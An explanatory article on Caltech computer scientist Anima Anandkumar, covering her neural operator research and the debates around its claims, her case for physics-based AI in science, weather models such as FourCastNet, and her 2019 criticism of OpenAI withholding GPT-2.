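# Anima Anandkumar's views on AI for science, research ethics and AI hype

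## Anandkumar's career and how neural operators work

Anima Anandkumar is an Indian-born computer scientist and the Bren Professor of Computing and Mathematical Sciences at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Her best-known work is on neural operators, a kind of neural network that simulates physical processes such as airflow or the spread of heat. She argues that AI will matter most to science once it can simulate physics, and that language models, the text-trained networks behind chatbots and AI agents, cannot do this alone. She has also taken public positions on the open release of AI models, bias, warnings that AI could cause human extinction, and conduct within machine learning. Several of these positions led to public disputes.

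### Career

Anandkumar studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and earned a doctorate from Cornell University in 2009, with a thesis on statistical inference spread across many devices. After a postdoc at MIT, she joined the University of California, Irvine, where she worked on learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees. From 2016 to 2018 she was a principal scientist at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business.

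In 2018 she took posts at both Caltech and the chip maker Nvidia, and campaigned to rename her field's main conference. At Caltech she co-founded the AI4Science initiative. Caltech's *Anima Anandkumar Appointed to UN Scientific Advisory Board* announced her seat on the 15-person board, which advises the UN Secretary-General. In an interview on the same page, she said that AI needs the laws of physics "deeply embedded" in it to be trustworthy. At Nvidia she led a research team for about five years, whose projects included the weather model FourCastNet. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented her neural operator work at the company's 2021 conference and encouraged her to take it further, according to the Reuters report *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (Dastin, 2026).

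According to Business Standard's *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (2026), Anandkumar and her husband, the engineer Benedikt Jenik, started their own company, Accelerated Understanding, in early 2024. They announced it on 25 August 2026, along with a physics model built on neural operators. In the company's tests, the model took in 5 trillion pieces of data in a single prompt. Dastin saw an offer letter that would have given the couple 35% of Project Prometheus, a rival venture backed by Jeff Bezos, but they kept building on their own. Anandkumar now has a commercial stake in a scientific thesis she had already held for years.

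In her earlier research, Anandkumar consistently looked for structure in a problem that would let a model learn with fewer computing resources or make its success provable. In *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* (2012), Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues used such structure to find hidden causes. Suppose each document has one unseen topic, and each topic has its own word frequencies. Counts of word pairs narrow down the topics but leave many candidate answers. Counts of word triples form a three-way table, or tensor, which under mild conditions splits into one piece per topic in only one way, so an algorithm can provably recover the topics. Two later papers, both co-authored by Anandkumar, used structure in gradients, the numbers by which training adjusts a network's weights. In *signSGD* (2018), Bernstein, Wang and colleagues had each machine in a cluster send only the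 sign of each gradient entry, which takes one bit instead of the usual 32. In *GaLore* (2024), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues saved memory by projecting gradients onto a small number of directions (a low-rank approximation). Her work on neural operators uses structure in the physics.

### From one grid to any grid

A partial differential equation (PDE) relates how a quantity changes in space to how it changes in time. The heat equation is about the simplest:

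$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \alpha \frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}$$

Here $u(x,t)$ is the temperature at point $x$ and time $t$, and the diffusivity $\alpha$ sets how fast heat spreads. The right-hand side is negative at points hotter than their surroundings and positive at colder ones, so temperature differences shrink over time.

A numerical solver approximates the solution step by step on a grid. For example, it stores the temperature at 64 points around a metal ring, calculates each point's change from its two neighbours, moves time forward a little and repeats. In the most basic scheme, a finer grid also requires shorter time steps to keep errors from growing out of control. On a ring of circumference $2\pi$ with $\alpha = 0.1$, one unit of time takes 21 steps with 64 points and 333 steps with 256 points. Four times as many points therefore require about 63 times the arithmetic,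 even in one dimension. Better schemes reduce this extra work but don't eliminate it. Climate models are the standard example. *Neural Operators for Accelerating Scientific Simulations and Design* (Azizzadenesheli, Kovachki and colleagues, 2023), an overview that Anandkumar co-wrote, points out that even the largest supercomputers cannot resolve storms and cloud turbulence faithfully.

A neural network can skip the steps. Researchers run the solver many times, collect pairs of starting states and results, and train a network to predict the result directly from the starting state. But an ordinary network maps between lists of fixed length, so one built for 64 temperatures can't accept 256. Convolutional networks, which slide a small filter along the data, accept both. However, a three-point filter covers only a quarter as much of the ring on the finer grid, so the same weights have a different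 effect. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues trained and tested a U-Net, a popular convolutional design, on one grid at a time. Its error grew as the grids got finer unless they enlarged the filter.

A neural operator learns a map from one function to another. Its basic layer is

$$v'(x) = \sigma\Big(W v(x) + \int \kappa(x,y)\, v(y)\, dy\Big)$$

where $v(x)$ is a short list of features at the point $x$. The matrix $W$ acts on each point by itself. The kernel $\kappa(x,y)$ is a learned function that sets how much the value at $y$ affects the result at $x$, and the integral adds up those effects over the whole domain. Finally $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function; without it, a stack of layers would collapse into a single linear map.

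A computer approximates the integral with a sum, $\sum_i \kappa(x,y_i)\,v(y_i)\,\Delta y_i$, where $\Delta y_i$ is the spacing between points. Weighting each term by this spacing lets the layer work on different grids. With 256 points instead of 64, there are four times as many terms, each with a quarter of the weight, so both sums approximate the same integral. As the grid gets finer, the output converges to a single limit, a property called discretization convergence. People have taken this property to guarantee more than it does.

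On her official profile, Caltech credits Anima Anandkumar with inventing neural operators. Reuters says she "helped pioneer" them, which is closer to the record. The work came from a group that included the mathematician Andrew Stuart and the mechanics and materials researcher Kaushik Bhattacharya. Another team, Lu, Jin and Karniadakis, had published a related network, DeepONet, in 2019.

### The Fourier version

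The sum has a price. Every point affects every other, so $n$ points need about $n^2$ operations per layer. Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, with Anandkumar as senior author, found a cheaper route. They assumed that the kernel depends only on the displacement $x-y$, so that influence works the same way everywhere. The integral is then a convolution, and a convolution in space amounts to plain multiplication once the data are in the form of waves. Each layer of the resulting Fourier neural operator (FNO) works as follows:

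1. Split the features into waves with the fast Fourier transform. Mode $k$ is the wave that repeats $k$ times across the domain.
2. Keep the lowest modes and drop the rest. Li and colleagues kept 16 in one dimension and 12 per direction in two.
3. Multiply each surviving mode by its own matrix of learned weights.
4. Transform back to the grid, add $Wv(x)$ and apply $\sigma$.

The full network first expands the input into more features per point, then applies four such layers, then reduces the result to the desired quantity. The computation required for a layer grows roughly as $n \log n$.

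Heat on the ring shows why so few modes can be enough. Take $\alpha = 0.1$ again and let one unit of time pass. The second derivative of $\cos kx$ is $-k^2 \cos kx$, so the heat equation leaves the shape of each wave alone and only shrinks it, by a factor of $e^{-0.1k^2}$. That factor is 0.905 for $k=1$, 0.082 for $k=5$ and 0.00005 for $k=10$. A starting temperature of

$$\cos x + \cos 5x + \cos 10x$$

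therefore becomes

$$0.905\cos x + 0.082\cos 5x + 0.00005\cos 10x$$

Every mode above the tenth shrinks to less than six millionths of its original size, so a single Fourier layer with ten modes and no $W$ or $\sigma$ solves this problem almost perfectly. Its learned weights are just the ten multipliers. These don't depend on the grid, so mode 5 shrinks to 0.082 of its height whether the ring has 64 points or 256.

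Most equations of interest are nonlinear, so their waves interact. Squaring $\cos 10x$ gives $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos 20x$, which contains a wave with half the original wavelength. The function $\sigma$ creates new modes in much the same way, so an FNO can produce detail finer than the modes it keeps. Li and colleagues report that in one fluid problem, cutting the true solution off at 20 modes caused an error of about 2%, while an FNO that kept 12 modes per layer got within 1%.

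The team's headline figures date from 2020. On a 256 × 256 grid, the FNO solved the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, in 0.005 seconds, while the solver took 2.2 seconds. The team then used both on an inverse problem, inferring the initial state of a flow from sparse, noisy later measurements. This required 30,000 runs, which took two and a half minutes with the FNO and over 18 hours with the solver. Generating the data and training the network had taken 12 hours, so the FNO was faster even with that time included.

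Accuracy depended on the fluid and the amount of training data. For a viscous, well-behaved flow, the error was under 1% with 1,000 training examples. At a tenth of that viscosity, the error was about 8% with 10,000 examples, and every network in the comparison had an error above 15% with 1,000. These percentages measure how far the networks' output was from that of the solver that generated the training data. An FNO of this kind is therefore a fast approximation of a solver, and somebody still has to run that solver thousands of times to produce the training data.

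### The dispute over resolution

In the 2020 paper, Li and colleagues also made a claim that is still disputed. They trained an FNO on flows with 64 × 64 points in space and 20 in time, ran it at 256 × 256 × 80, and showed a picture in which the prediction and the true solution look alike. They called this zero-shot super-resolution, meaning that a model trained on a coarse grid can predict on a finer one with no further training. *Neural Operator* (2021), the longer treatment of the theory, repeats the example. By 2023, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues were presenting super-resolution as "a direct consequence" of discretization convergence.

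The claim holds for heat on a ring, because the fine modes die out. In turbulence they matter, because large eddies keep feeding energy into small ones. A 64-point grid cannot represent anything above mode 32. Worse, it makes higher modes look like lower ones, an effect called aliasing. Sampled at 64 points, mode 40 has the same values as mode 24. No network architecture can learn from coarse data what the data do not contain.

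Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, turned the intuition into a theorem. They built a family of very simple operators whose outputs agree at every coarse grid point and differ in between. One example is enough to learn such an operator perfectly on the coarse grid. On a grid $m$ times finer, every method has a mean squared error of at least

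$$\frac{a^2}{4}\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)$$

where $a$ is a lower bound on the size of the inputs. For the step from 64 to 256 points that is $3a^2/16$, and more training examples do not reduce it. They also separate two ideas that the 2023 overview had run together. Discretization convergence concerns finer *inputs*. Super-resolution requires correct *outputs* at points where the network never saw an answer.

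The theorem describes a worst case, and its operators are artificial. Subedi and Tewari also prove that super-resolution works if the outputs are Hölder continuous, which roughly means that nearby points cannot have wildly different values. Solutions of many equations, including the heat equation, meet this condition. A turbulent flow may also meet it but still change so much between coarse grid points that the guarantee is of little practical use.

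The FNO did worse in experiments than this theory requires. Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025), in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, tested it on three standard problems: Darcy flow (fluid seeping through porous ground), Burgers' equation (a one-dimensional model of a fluid) and Navier–Stokes. They split super-resolution into two skills, handling finer waves than the training data had and handling more grid points when the waves stay the same. The FNOs failed at the first, as expected. To test the second, the researchers filtered all the data to remove everything above a fixed frequency, so the finer grids held no new information. The FNOs still put energy into frequencies that neither the training data nor the test data contained. Their error varied across test grids by a factor of two on Burgers' equation and ten on Navier–Stokes.

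This second failure is more damaging because missing information cannot explain it. A plausible mechanism is that $\sigma$ generates high-frequency waves inside the network, the coarse grid represents them as low-frequency ones during training (aliasing), and the weights adjust to this error. On a finer grid, the error would no longer be there, so the weights would no longer fit. Anandkumar and her co-authors had written in 2021 that aliasing inside an FNO is unavoidable when all its modes are active, but that it rarely does harm in practice.

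They had also conceded the first failure that year, and offered a remedy. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Learning Partial Differential Equations*, call the lack of fine detail a "fundamental limitation" of learning from data alone. Their physics-informed neural operator (PINO) gets the detail from the equation. Training penalises two things: disagreement with the coarse data, and violation of the PDE on a *finer* grid. The second penalty needs no solver output, because anyone who knows the equation can check whether a candidate solution satisfies it. These are the errors they report on the finest test grid:

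| Problem | Grid of the data | Grid of the PDE penalty | Finest test grid | Error, data only | Error, data and PDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 32 × 25 | 128 × 100 | 128 × 100 | 3.76% | 0.38% |
| Darcy | 11 × 11 | 61 × 61 | 211 × 211 | 9.46% | 1.58% |
| Kolmogorov flow | 64 × 64 × 33 | 256 × 256 × 65 | 256 × 256 × 65 | 8.30% | 6.01% |

The penalty works on the first two problems. Without it, the Burgers error is 0.32% on the training grid and ten times that on a grid twice as fine. Adding the penalty keeps the error below 0.4% on every grid tested.

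The evidence is weaker for the hard case, Kolmogorov flow, which is a turbulent flow under a steady force. The error hardly changes with resolution in either column, so it barely reflects the fine detail at issue. The argument for PINO relies on a different plot, of the energy at each scale, where its curve matches the truth almost exactly. But a simulation can have the right amount of energy in small eddies and still put the eddies in the wrong places. In slides for the US National AI Advisory Committee, Anandkumar (2024) said that PINO "perfectly learns physical effects at all scales", above a picture of training data at 64 × 64 and a prediction at 256 × 256. "Perfectly" is too strong, because the error was 6% in the Kolmogorov test, which used the same spatial grids.

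Sakarvadia and colleagues also tried a physics penalty, but the more weight they gave it, the less accurate the FNO became, even on its training grid. They suspect that the combined objective is hard to optimise. This need not contradict the 2021 results. PINO depends on applying the penalty on a finer grid than the data's, because a penalty on the same grid adds little information about waves too short for that grid to represent. Sakarvadia and colleagues don't mention using a finer grid in the main text of their 2025 paper.

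A deeper limit on the physics remedy is that it requires the equation. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues list among the strengths of neural operators their ability to learn directly from observations when scientists know the governing laws only in part, but in those cases there is no complete PDE to enforce. Conservation laws and symmetries can partly replace it, but they constrain the fine detail less tightly.

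The remaining option is to include some fine-resolution data in training. Sakarvadia and colleagues trained on mixed resolutions, in one case with 70% of the examples from the coarsest grid and 10% from each of three finer ones, and got good accuracy on all four with modest computation. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025), a practical guide, similarly advises anyone who wants predictions at new resolutions not to train the network as though it had one fixed grid, and to tune it carefully to limit aliasing. This approach is no longer zero-shot, and it requires running fine simulations. But it still uses an advantage of neural operators, since an ordinary fixed-grid network could not have trained on mixed resolutions at all.

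## The argument that science needs AI trained on physics as well as text

Anandkumar's case for neural operators starts from a view of what slows science down. Anandkumar (2026), in *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?*, sets it out most fully. The essay appeared in *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, and its argument has four premises:

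1. Science is short of ways to test ideas quickly and cheaply. It is not short of ideas.
2. A model trained on text alone cannot tell which ideas will work in the physical world.
3. A model trained only on examples, even physical ones, does badly on cases unlike them.
4. A model that combines data with physical law can predict well enough to replace many experiments.

She concludes that science needs a foundation model for physics, meaning one large model that covers many kinds of physical process, and that neural operators are the way to build it. She thinks language models have a role but are "not the complete answer".

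### Ideas and tests

Anandkumar compares discovery to searching for a needle in a haystack, and points out that an AI that adds hay only makes the search longer. Her example is the announcement that AI had discovered 2.2 million new material structures. She writes that later experiments showed that many of the materials did not work as predicted.

Three papers that Anandkumar co-wrote fit this view. In each, a language model guessed freely because wrong guesses did almost no harm. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 play Minecraft by writing short programs. The game ran each program, and GPT-4 used the results and error messages to rewrite it until it worked. The agent collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write reward functions, the code that scores a robot's behaviour during training. A physics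 simulator then trained a robot with each one and reported how well it did. GPT-4's reward functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) connected a language model to Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. The model proposes a step and Lean accepts or rejects it.

But better ideas can also speed up a search. If one idea in a hundred works, finding one that works takes a hundred tests on average. An AI whose ideas work one time in ten cuts that to ten tests, which saves as much time as a simulator that makes every test ten times faster. In some fields, most obviously mathematics, good ideas really are scarce.

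On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* answered a question about fluids that had been open for roughly 90 years. The proof shows that a smooth force can make the speed of a fluid initially at rest grow without bound in a finite time, while the fluid's energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents, running on an internal model, found the proof in 88 hours. A second model took another 17 hours to formalise it in Lean. Faster checking would not have produced this proof in 1990, because nobody had yet found a proof to check.

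The central idea came partly from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose work the agents relied on heavily, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The mathematicians had built singularities, points where the speed becomes infinite, by combining infinitely many well-behaved solutions. Their construction needed a force that wasn't smooth, and the agents found a way to keep the force smooth.

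In her essay, Anandkumar had used this problem to show what AI still lacked. She wrote that neural networks had helped by searching for solutions numerically, but humans had so far done the symbolic analysis. She asked whether anyone could build an AI that does both. Within the year, language-model agents did the symbolic part, starting from a method that Martínez-Zoroa had developed without computers. Anandkumar had also called a verifier such as Lean essential for long proofs, because errors would otherwise accumulate. The agents produced their proof before the formalisation began, although they could run code and may have checked some steps that way.

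The proof therefore weakens the premise that testing limits science, at least where ideas are easy to test. It also counts against the broadest form of the premise about extrapolation, that AI trained on known examples cannot discover anything truly new. It does not bear on the premise about text and the physical world, because the equations treat a fluid as infinitely divisible, while real fluids consist of molecules. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof has no immediate practical consequences.

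### What a language model knows about matter

Most laboratory science has no automatic checker like Lean. A hypothesis about an enzyme or an alloy can be logically consistent and still fail, and Anandkumar thinks text alone is unlikely to show which ones will. In October 2026 she told Business Standard that language-only models lack "physical grounding" and so cannot simulate what would happen in an experiment.

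OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, tested this premise in protein design. It describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates to test. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) that 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) bound their targets, with successes on all five. RFdiffusion, a specialised model, achieved 19% in its original 2023 paper. OpenAI accepts that its rate was lower, but says such rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers screen candidates and what they count as binding.

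In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 rewrote parts of antibodies and nanobodies (small antibody fragments), an easier task because the originals already bound their targets. Binding was seen in 128 of 182 nanobody designs and 179 of 272 antibody designs. On a computer benchmark for building proteins around a given structural feature, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% from RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

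These results weaken the premise that text alone cannot show what will work, because a general-purpose model worked out shapes that bind real molecules. They don't refute it, because specialised models wrote the sequences and did the screening, and nobody has reported how many designs would have bound without them. The results strengthen the premise about testing, since about nine in ten candidates failed even after screening, and only laboratory tests showed which ones.

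Anthropic divided the work differently. In an August 2026 experiment described in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026), its Claude models installed and ran existing protein-design software. Two outside laboratories found that 354 of 1,320 designs bound, about 27%, with successes on 14 of 15 targets. This rate is not comparable with OpenAI's because the targets and screening differed. The physical knowledge came from specialised models, as Anandkumar would expect, but those models had learned from protein data, and the experiment did not need a neural operator.

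The main objection to her premise about text is that, as of 2026, few researchers use a language model on text alone. An agent can write a numerical solver, run it and read the result, much as GPT-4 used a conventional simulator in Eureka. If that is enough, science needs good simulators and a language model to operate them. Researchers would then choose between neural operators and conventional solvers based on accuracy and the amount of computing required.

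Anandkumar argues that physics simulations get too large for transformers, the network design behind today's language models. In the podcast notes for Latent Space's *We have foundation models for language, not for physics*, she says that industrial simulations start at a few hundred grid points per dimension, which adds up to hundreds of billions of inputs: "So forget ever having a transformer for anything of this scale." For example, 700 points in each of three spatial dimensions and in time make 240 billion inputs. A standard transformer relates every input to every other, which here means about $6 \times 10^{22}$ pairs in each layer.

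This is a good argument against feeding raw physical data, point by point, into a standard transformer, but it does not apply to an agent that runs a solver and reads a summary of its output. Researchers can also group neighbouring points into one input, and Anandkumar herself lists a transformer neural operator among the designs that work at any resolution.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

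Anandkumar thinks that training a model on physical measurements instead of text does not solve the problem if the model learns only from examples. She argues that such models extrapolate badly and overconfidently. She suggests that some of their early successes came from luck or from cases close to the training data.

The best evidence comes from her own weather model, FourCastNet. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied gray swans, storms that are physically possible but so rare that the training data contain none. To simulate this, they trained one version of FourCastNet on the full weather record for 1979–2015 and another on the same record without any cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest on the hurricane scale. They then tested both on real Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The version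 trained without the stronger cyclones could not forecast these storms accurately. It still forecast ordinary global weather about as well as the full version, so the usual accuracy scores would not have revealed the failure.

Anandkumar cites this study to say that "some" AI weather models cannot forecast gray swans. She does not mention that the model in the study was FourCastNet, her own product. The result supports her premise but also counts against FourCastNet.

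However, when Sun and colleagues removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, FourCastNet kept some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently by applying what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. This fits the explanation in Anandkumar's essay of why AI models forecast hurricanes well from so few examples. She writes that warm ocean air rising into a storm leaves a distinctive pattern, which a network can learn quickly. "Extrapolation" therefore covers several abilities, and FourCastNet has some of them.

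This premise also doesn't show that her remedy would work. The equations of motion hold for strong storms as well as weak ones, so it is reasonable to hope that a model with physics built in would do better. Testing this would require training such a model on the same censored record, and she reports no such test in her essay. The newest FourCastNet still learns from the historical record. Its developers used the years 2012 to 2016 for the last stage of training to allow for drift in the climate, which helps with gradual change but not with a storm unlike any before.

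### Forecasting the weather without a solver

Neural operators have their strongest claim to have replaced numerical solvers in weather forecasting. Anandkumar co-wrote papers on two versions of one such model, FourCastNet. Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) described the original in *FourCastNet*. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) redesigned it for a sphere in *FourCastNet 3* and trained it to produce ensembles, sets of slightly different forecasts that show how uncertain the outcome is. Both versions were trained on ERA5, a record of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts makes by combining observations with its own physical model.

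| | FourCastNet (2022) | FourCastNet 3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | ERA5, 1979–2015 | ERA5, 1980–2016 |
| Grid | 0.25°, about 28 km | 0.25°, about 28 km |
| Time for a forecast | One week in under 2 seconds | 15 days in 60 seconds on one graphics chip |
| Reported speed-up over the European centre | About 45,000 times, counting computer time | About 60 times, counting elapsed time |
| Skill against the European centre | Similar at short range for large-scale variables, better for rain | Better than its ensemble |

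Anandkumar writes that the neural operator weather model is tens of thousands of times faster than physics-based forecasts and also more accurate. Different versions of the model support these two claims. The 2022 version was that much faster, but it matched the accuracy of the European centre's forecasts only at short range and on the main variables. The 2025 version is clearly more accurate than physics-based forecasts, but 60 times faster rather than tens of thousands.

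Even that figure of 60 is rough, as Bonev and colleagues acknowledge. The European model took about an hour on a 9 km grid, which is three times finer in each direction than FourCastNet 3's. A solver needs roughly 30 times the arithmetic for that much detail, because it must also take shorter time steps. But the European model used 96 processors, while FourCastNet 3 used one graphics chip.

The essay also exaggerates in saying that FourCastNet 3 surpasses other AI weather models in medium-range skill. Bonev and colleagues say that it "nearly matches" GenCast, Google DeepMind's model, and runs about eight times faster. They tested it on the weather of 2020, which was not in the training data. It is still remarkable that a model can beat the European centre's ensemble with a forecast that takes a minute to produce.

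It is less clear that this success comes from physical law. Neither version learned by checking its output against the equations of the atmosphere. Physics entered through the ERA5 data, as Anandkumar says, and in FourCastNet 3 also through its spherical geometry and a rule that keeps quantities of water from going negative. Weather forecasting therefore shows how far good data and the right symmetries can go, but it provides little evidence about training on the equations themselves.

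A weather model feeds each six-hour prediction back in as its next input, so small errors can grow until the output is nonsense. Anandkumar's strongest claim for the geometry is that FourCastNet stays stable for months or years, while other AI weather models become unstable because they treat the globe as a rectangle and distort the poles. The claim about FourCastNet's stability holds up, since her colleagues reported stable runs of a simulated year with an earlier spherical version, and Bonev and colleagues report realistic detail after 60 days.

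The second part is too broad. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2024) presents NeuralGCM, which calculates large-scale air motion with a numerical solver and uses a neural network for clouds, rain and other fine processes. On a coarse grid, 22 of its 37 test runs stayed stable for 40 simulated years, so the model can run stably for decades, though far from reliably.

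Anandkumar could reply that NeuralGCM is a hybrid and so not an AI weather model in her sense. Her essay cites it as an example of hybrids, which add AI corrections to a solver. She argues that hybrids are typically slow and not differentiable, so a designer cannot trace how a small change in the input affects the output. But NeuralGCM is differentiable throughout and needs much less computing power than conventional climate models. She also reports a proof that corrections learned on a coarse grid have built-in limits that neural operators avoid. The proof may well be right about the standard kind of correction, but NeuralGCM shows that hybrids can avoid the practical faults she lists.

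### A catheter, and the trouble with speed-ups

Anandkumar's favourite example for the claim that AI can replace experiments is a urinary catheter. Bacteria can swim upstream along the wall of the tube and infect the patient. In *AI-Aided Geometric Design of Anti-Infection Catheters* (2024), Zhou, Wan and colleagues proposed placing triangular obstacles inside the tube to disrupt the bacteria. A neural operator trained on simulations predicted how bacteria would spread with obstacles of different shapes, and the team used it to find the best shape. They then tested the design in the laboratory with *E. coli*, using small flow channels and 3D-printed prototypes. Contamination at the upstream end fell by a factor of 10 to 100. Anandkumar gives only the upper figure. The tests involved no patients, so the catheter's effect on infections is unknown.

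The catheter is a success for simulation, since the team compared many designs on a computer before printing and testing one. But for decades engineers have used solvers to avoid building prototypes, and a solver produced the training data here too. The researchers also already knew how bacteria swim upstream. Simulation can replace an experiment when the relevant physics is known and the computation is feasible. Researchers run many experiments because one of those conditions isn't met. Anandkumar notes that, with current methods, exactly solving the equations of quantum mechanics for a molecule of about a hundred electrons would take longer than the age of the universe.

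If the neural operator's contribution is speed, it matters how people measure that speed. A network that gets two digits right can easily be faster than a solver computing ten. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak Baselines and Reporting Biases Lead to Overoptimism in Machine Learning for Fluid-Related Partial Differential Equations*, reviewed 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method and judged that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline. They argue that a fair comparison uses an efficient solver and matches the two methods for accuracy.

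The original Fourier neural operator result is open to this objection. The network was faster than a solver running on the same fine grid, but it was also much less accurate. A solver on a coarser grid might have matched the network's accuracy in far less time than the fine-grid solver took.

Anandkumar wrote after this review but does not answer it. She repeats that neural operators are "four to six orders of magnitude" faster in many areas, without saying how accurate the solvers used for comparison were. In her own example from chip manufacturing, the speed-up is six times. She has two partial defences. The European centre's forecast is a very strong baseline, so the complaint has little force against claims about FourCastNet 3's accuracy. Neural operators are also differentiable, so they can help to improve a design even when their speed advantage is modest.

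### What she says about language models and intelligence

Anandkumar's public statements on language models became sharper during 2026. The *Dædalus* essay in the winter/spring issue praises their results in mathematics and coding. By late August she was telling podcast listeners to forget about transformers for large-scale physics. She has been less specific about general intelligence. At her company's launch that month, she told Dastin that the "language-centric view of intelligence is humans at the centre", and that putting physics at the centre is a "nature-centric view". She was describing what intelligence should include, not predicting that language models will stop improving.

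By then she was also selling the alternative through her company, Accelerated Understanding. According to Business Standard, it already works with chip makers, which she declined to name. The essay's author note lists her Caltech post and her earlier jobs at Nvidia and Amazon, but not the company, which she had not yet announced. Her commercial interest makes independent comparisons more valuable, though it does not make her argument wrong. The most valuable would compare her models with language-model agents that run good conventional solvers on the same problem.

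## Views on AI hype, open release, bias and existential risk

In February 2019, five years before she started her company, Anandkumar publicly criticised OpenAI for withholding GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI thought people might misuse. It would be easy to read her criticism as a denial that AI is dangerous. But it could involve any of four separate claims, and her record is different on each:

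| Claim | Anandkumar's record |
|---|---|
| The danger is exaggerated | She hinted at this in 2019, about GPT-2 |
| Secrecy does not reduce the danger | She said this outright in 2019, about GPT-2 |
| Present harms deserve more attention | She called for more work on bias in 2022 and on misinformation in 2023, without ranking either against extinction |
| AI poses no existential risk | No direct statement in the interviews discussed below |

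The claims are independent. For example, a model can be dangerous even if hiding it achieves nothing.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 GB of internet text, and it could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. The company published a paper, some code and a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but withheld the full version, which had about 1.5 billion. Its reason, quoted in Howard (2019), *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, was that people might use large models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI called withholding the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

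Many machine learning researchers objected. François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, was among those who called it a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. According to CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed it as a chance to develop rules for publishing risky research, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

Later that month a podcast brought the two sides together in a live-streamed panel, which its makers describe in TWIML's *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019). Anandkumar, then at Nvidia, faced Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI. In VentureBeat's account, her argument had two premises:

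1. Withholding GPT-2 does little to stop malicious people, because they can rebuild it from published ideas, including OpenAI's own paper.
2. Withholding it hurts students and academics in marginalised communities, who have the fewest resources.

She concluded that OpenAI's approach was counterproductive. In this account, Chollet makes the further charge that OpenAI played up the danger for publicity. Anandkumar's remarks suggest a similar view, since she worried that the field was closing up "just because we suddenly feel there is a threat". But she added that "even if there is, it's not going to help", so her argument against secrecy applies even if the threat is real.

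Askell and Brundage replied that OpenAI was not highly confident that people would use the model for good more often than for bad. They also said OpenAI had considered giving vetted researchers access, which would have addressed part of her concern about academics.

Her two premises seem to conflict, because if anyone can rebuild GPT-2, poor researchers can too. Howard's estimate of the cost resolves this. He thought rebuilding it would take about $50,000 of computing, perhaps double that after trial and error, and at least a couple of months' work. A government running a disinformation campaign could afford that, but a student could not. The cost would also stop a lone troll or a small-time fraudster, so the dispute depends on which attackers matter most. Howard thought the most likely attacker was a foreign power, which favours Anandkumar's position. But he also saw value in a delay that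 gave defenders time to prepare, and he ended up undecided.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He worried most about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Campaigners had once flooded a US regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, but the comments were exposed by their nearly identical wording. GPT-2 could word each one differently. Zelikman conceded most of Anandkumar's premise about replication. He expected a copy online within months, and thought that the governments and corporations with most to gain could build their own. He still favoured withholding the model, partly because it gave lawmakers some opportunity to respond and let researchers practise on a low-stakes case before a serious one arose. The point about practice holds even if withholding GPT-2 prevented no misuse,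 so Anandkumar's argument is not an answer to it.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August. In its August report, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Anandkumar's employer, Nvidia, had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times as many as the original. She was right that well-funded groups could do it easily, but her argument had not allowed for voluntary restraint. By August nobody had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, had announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but he changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers.

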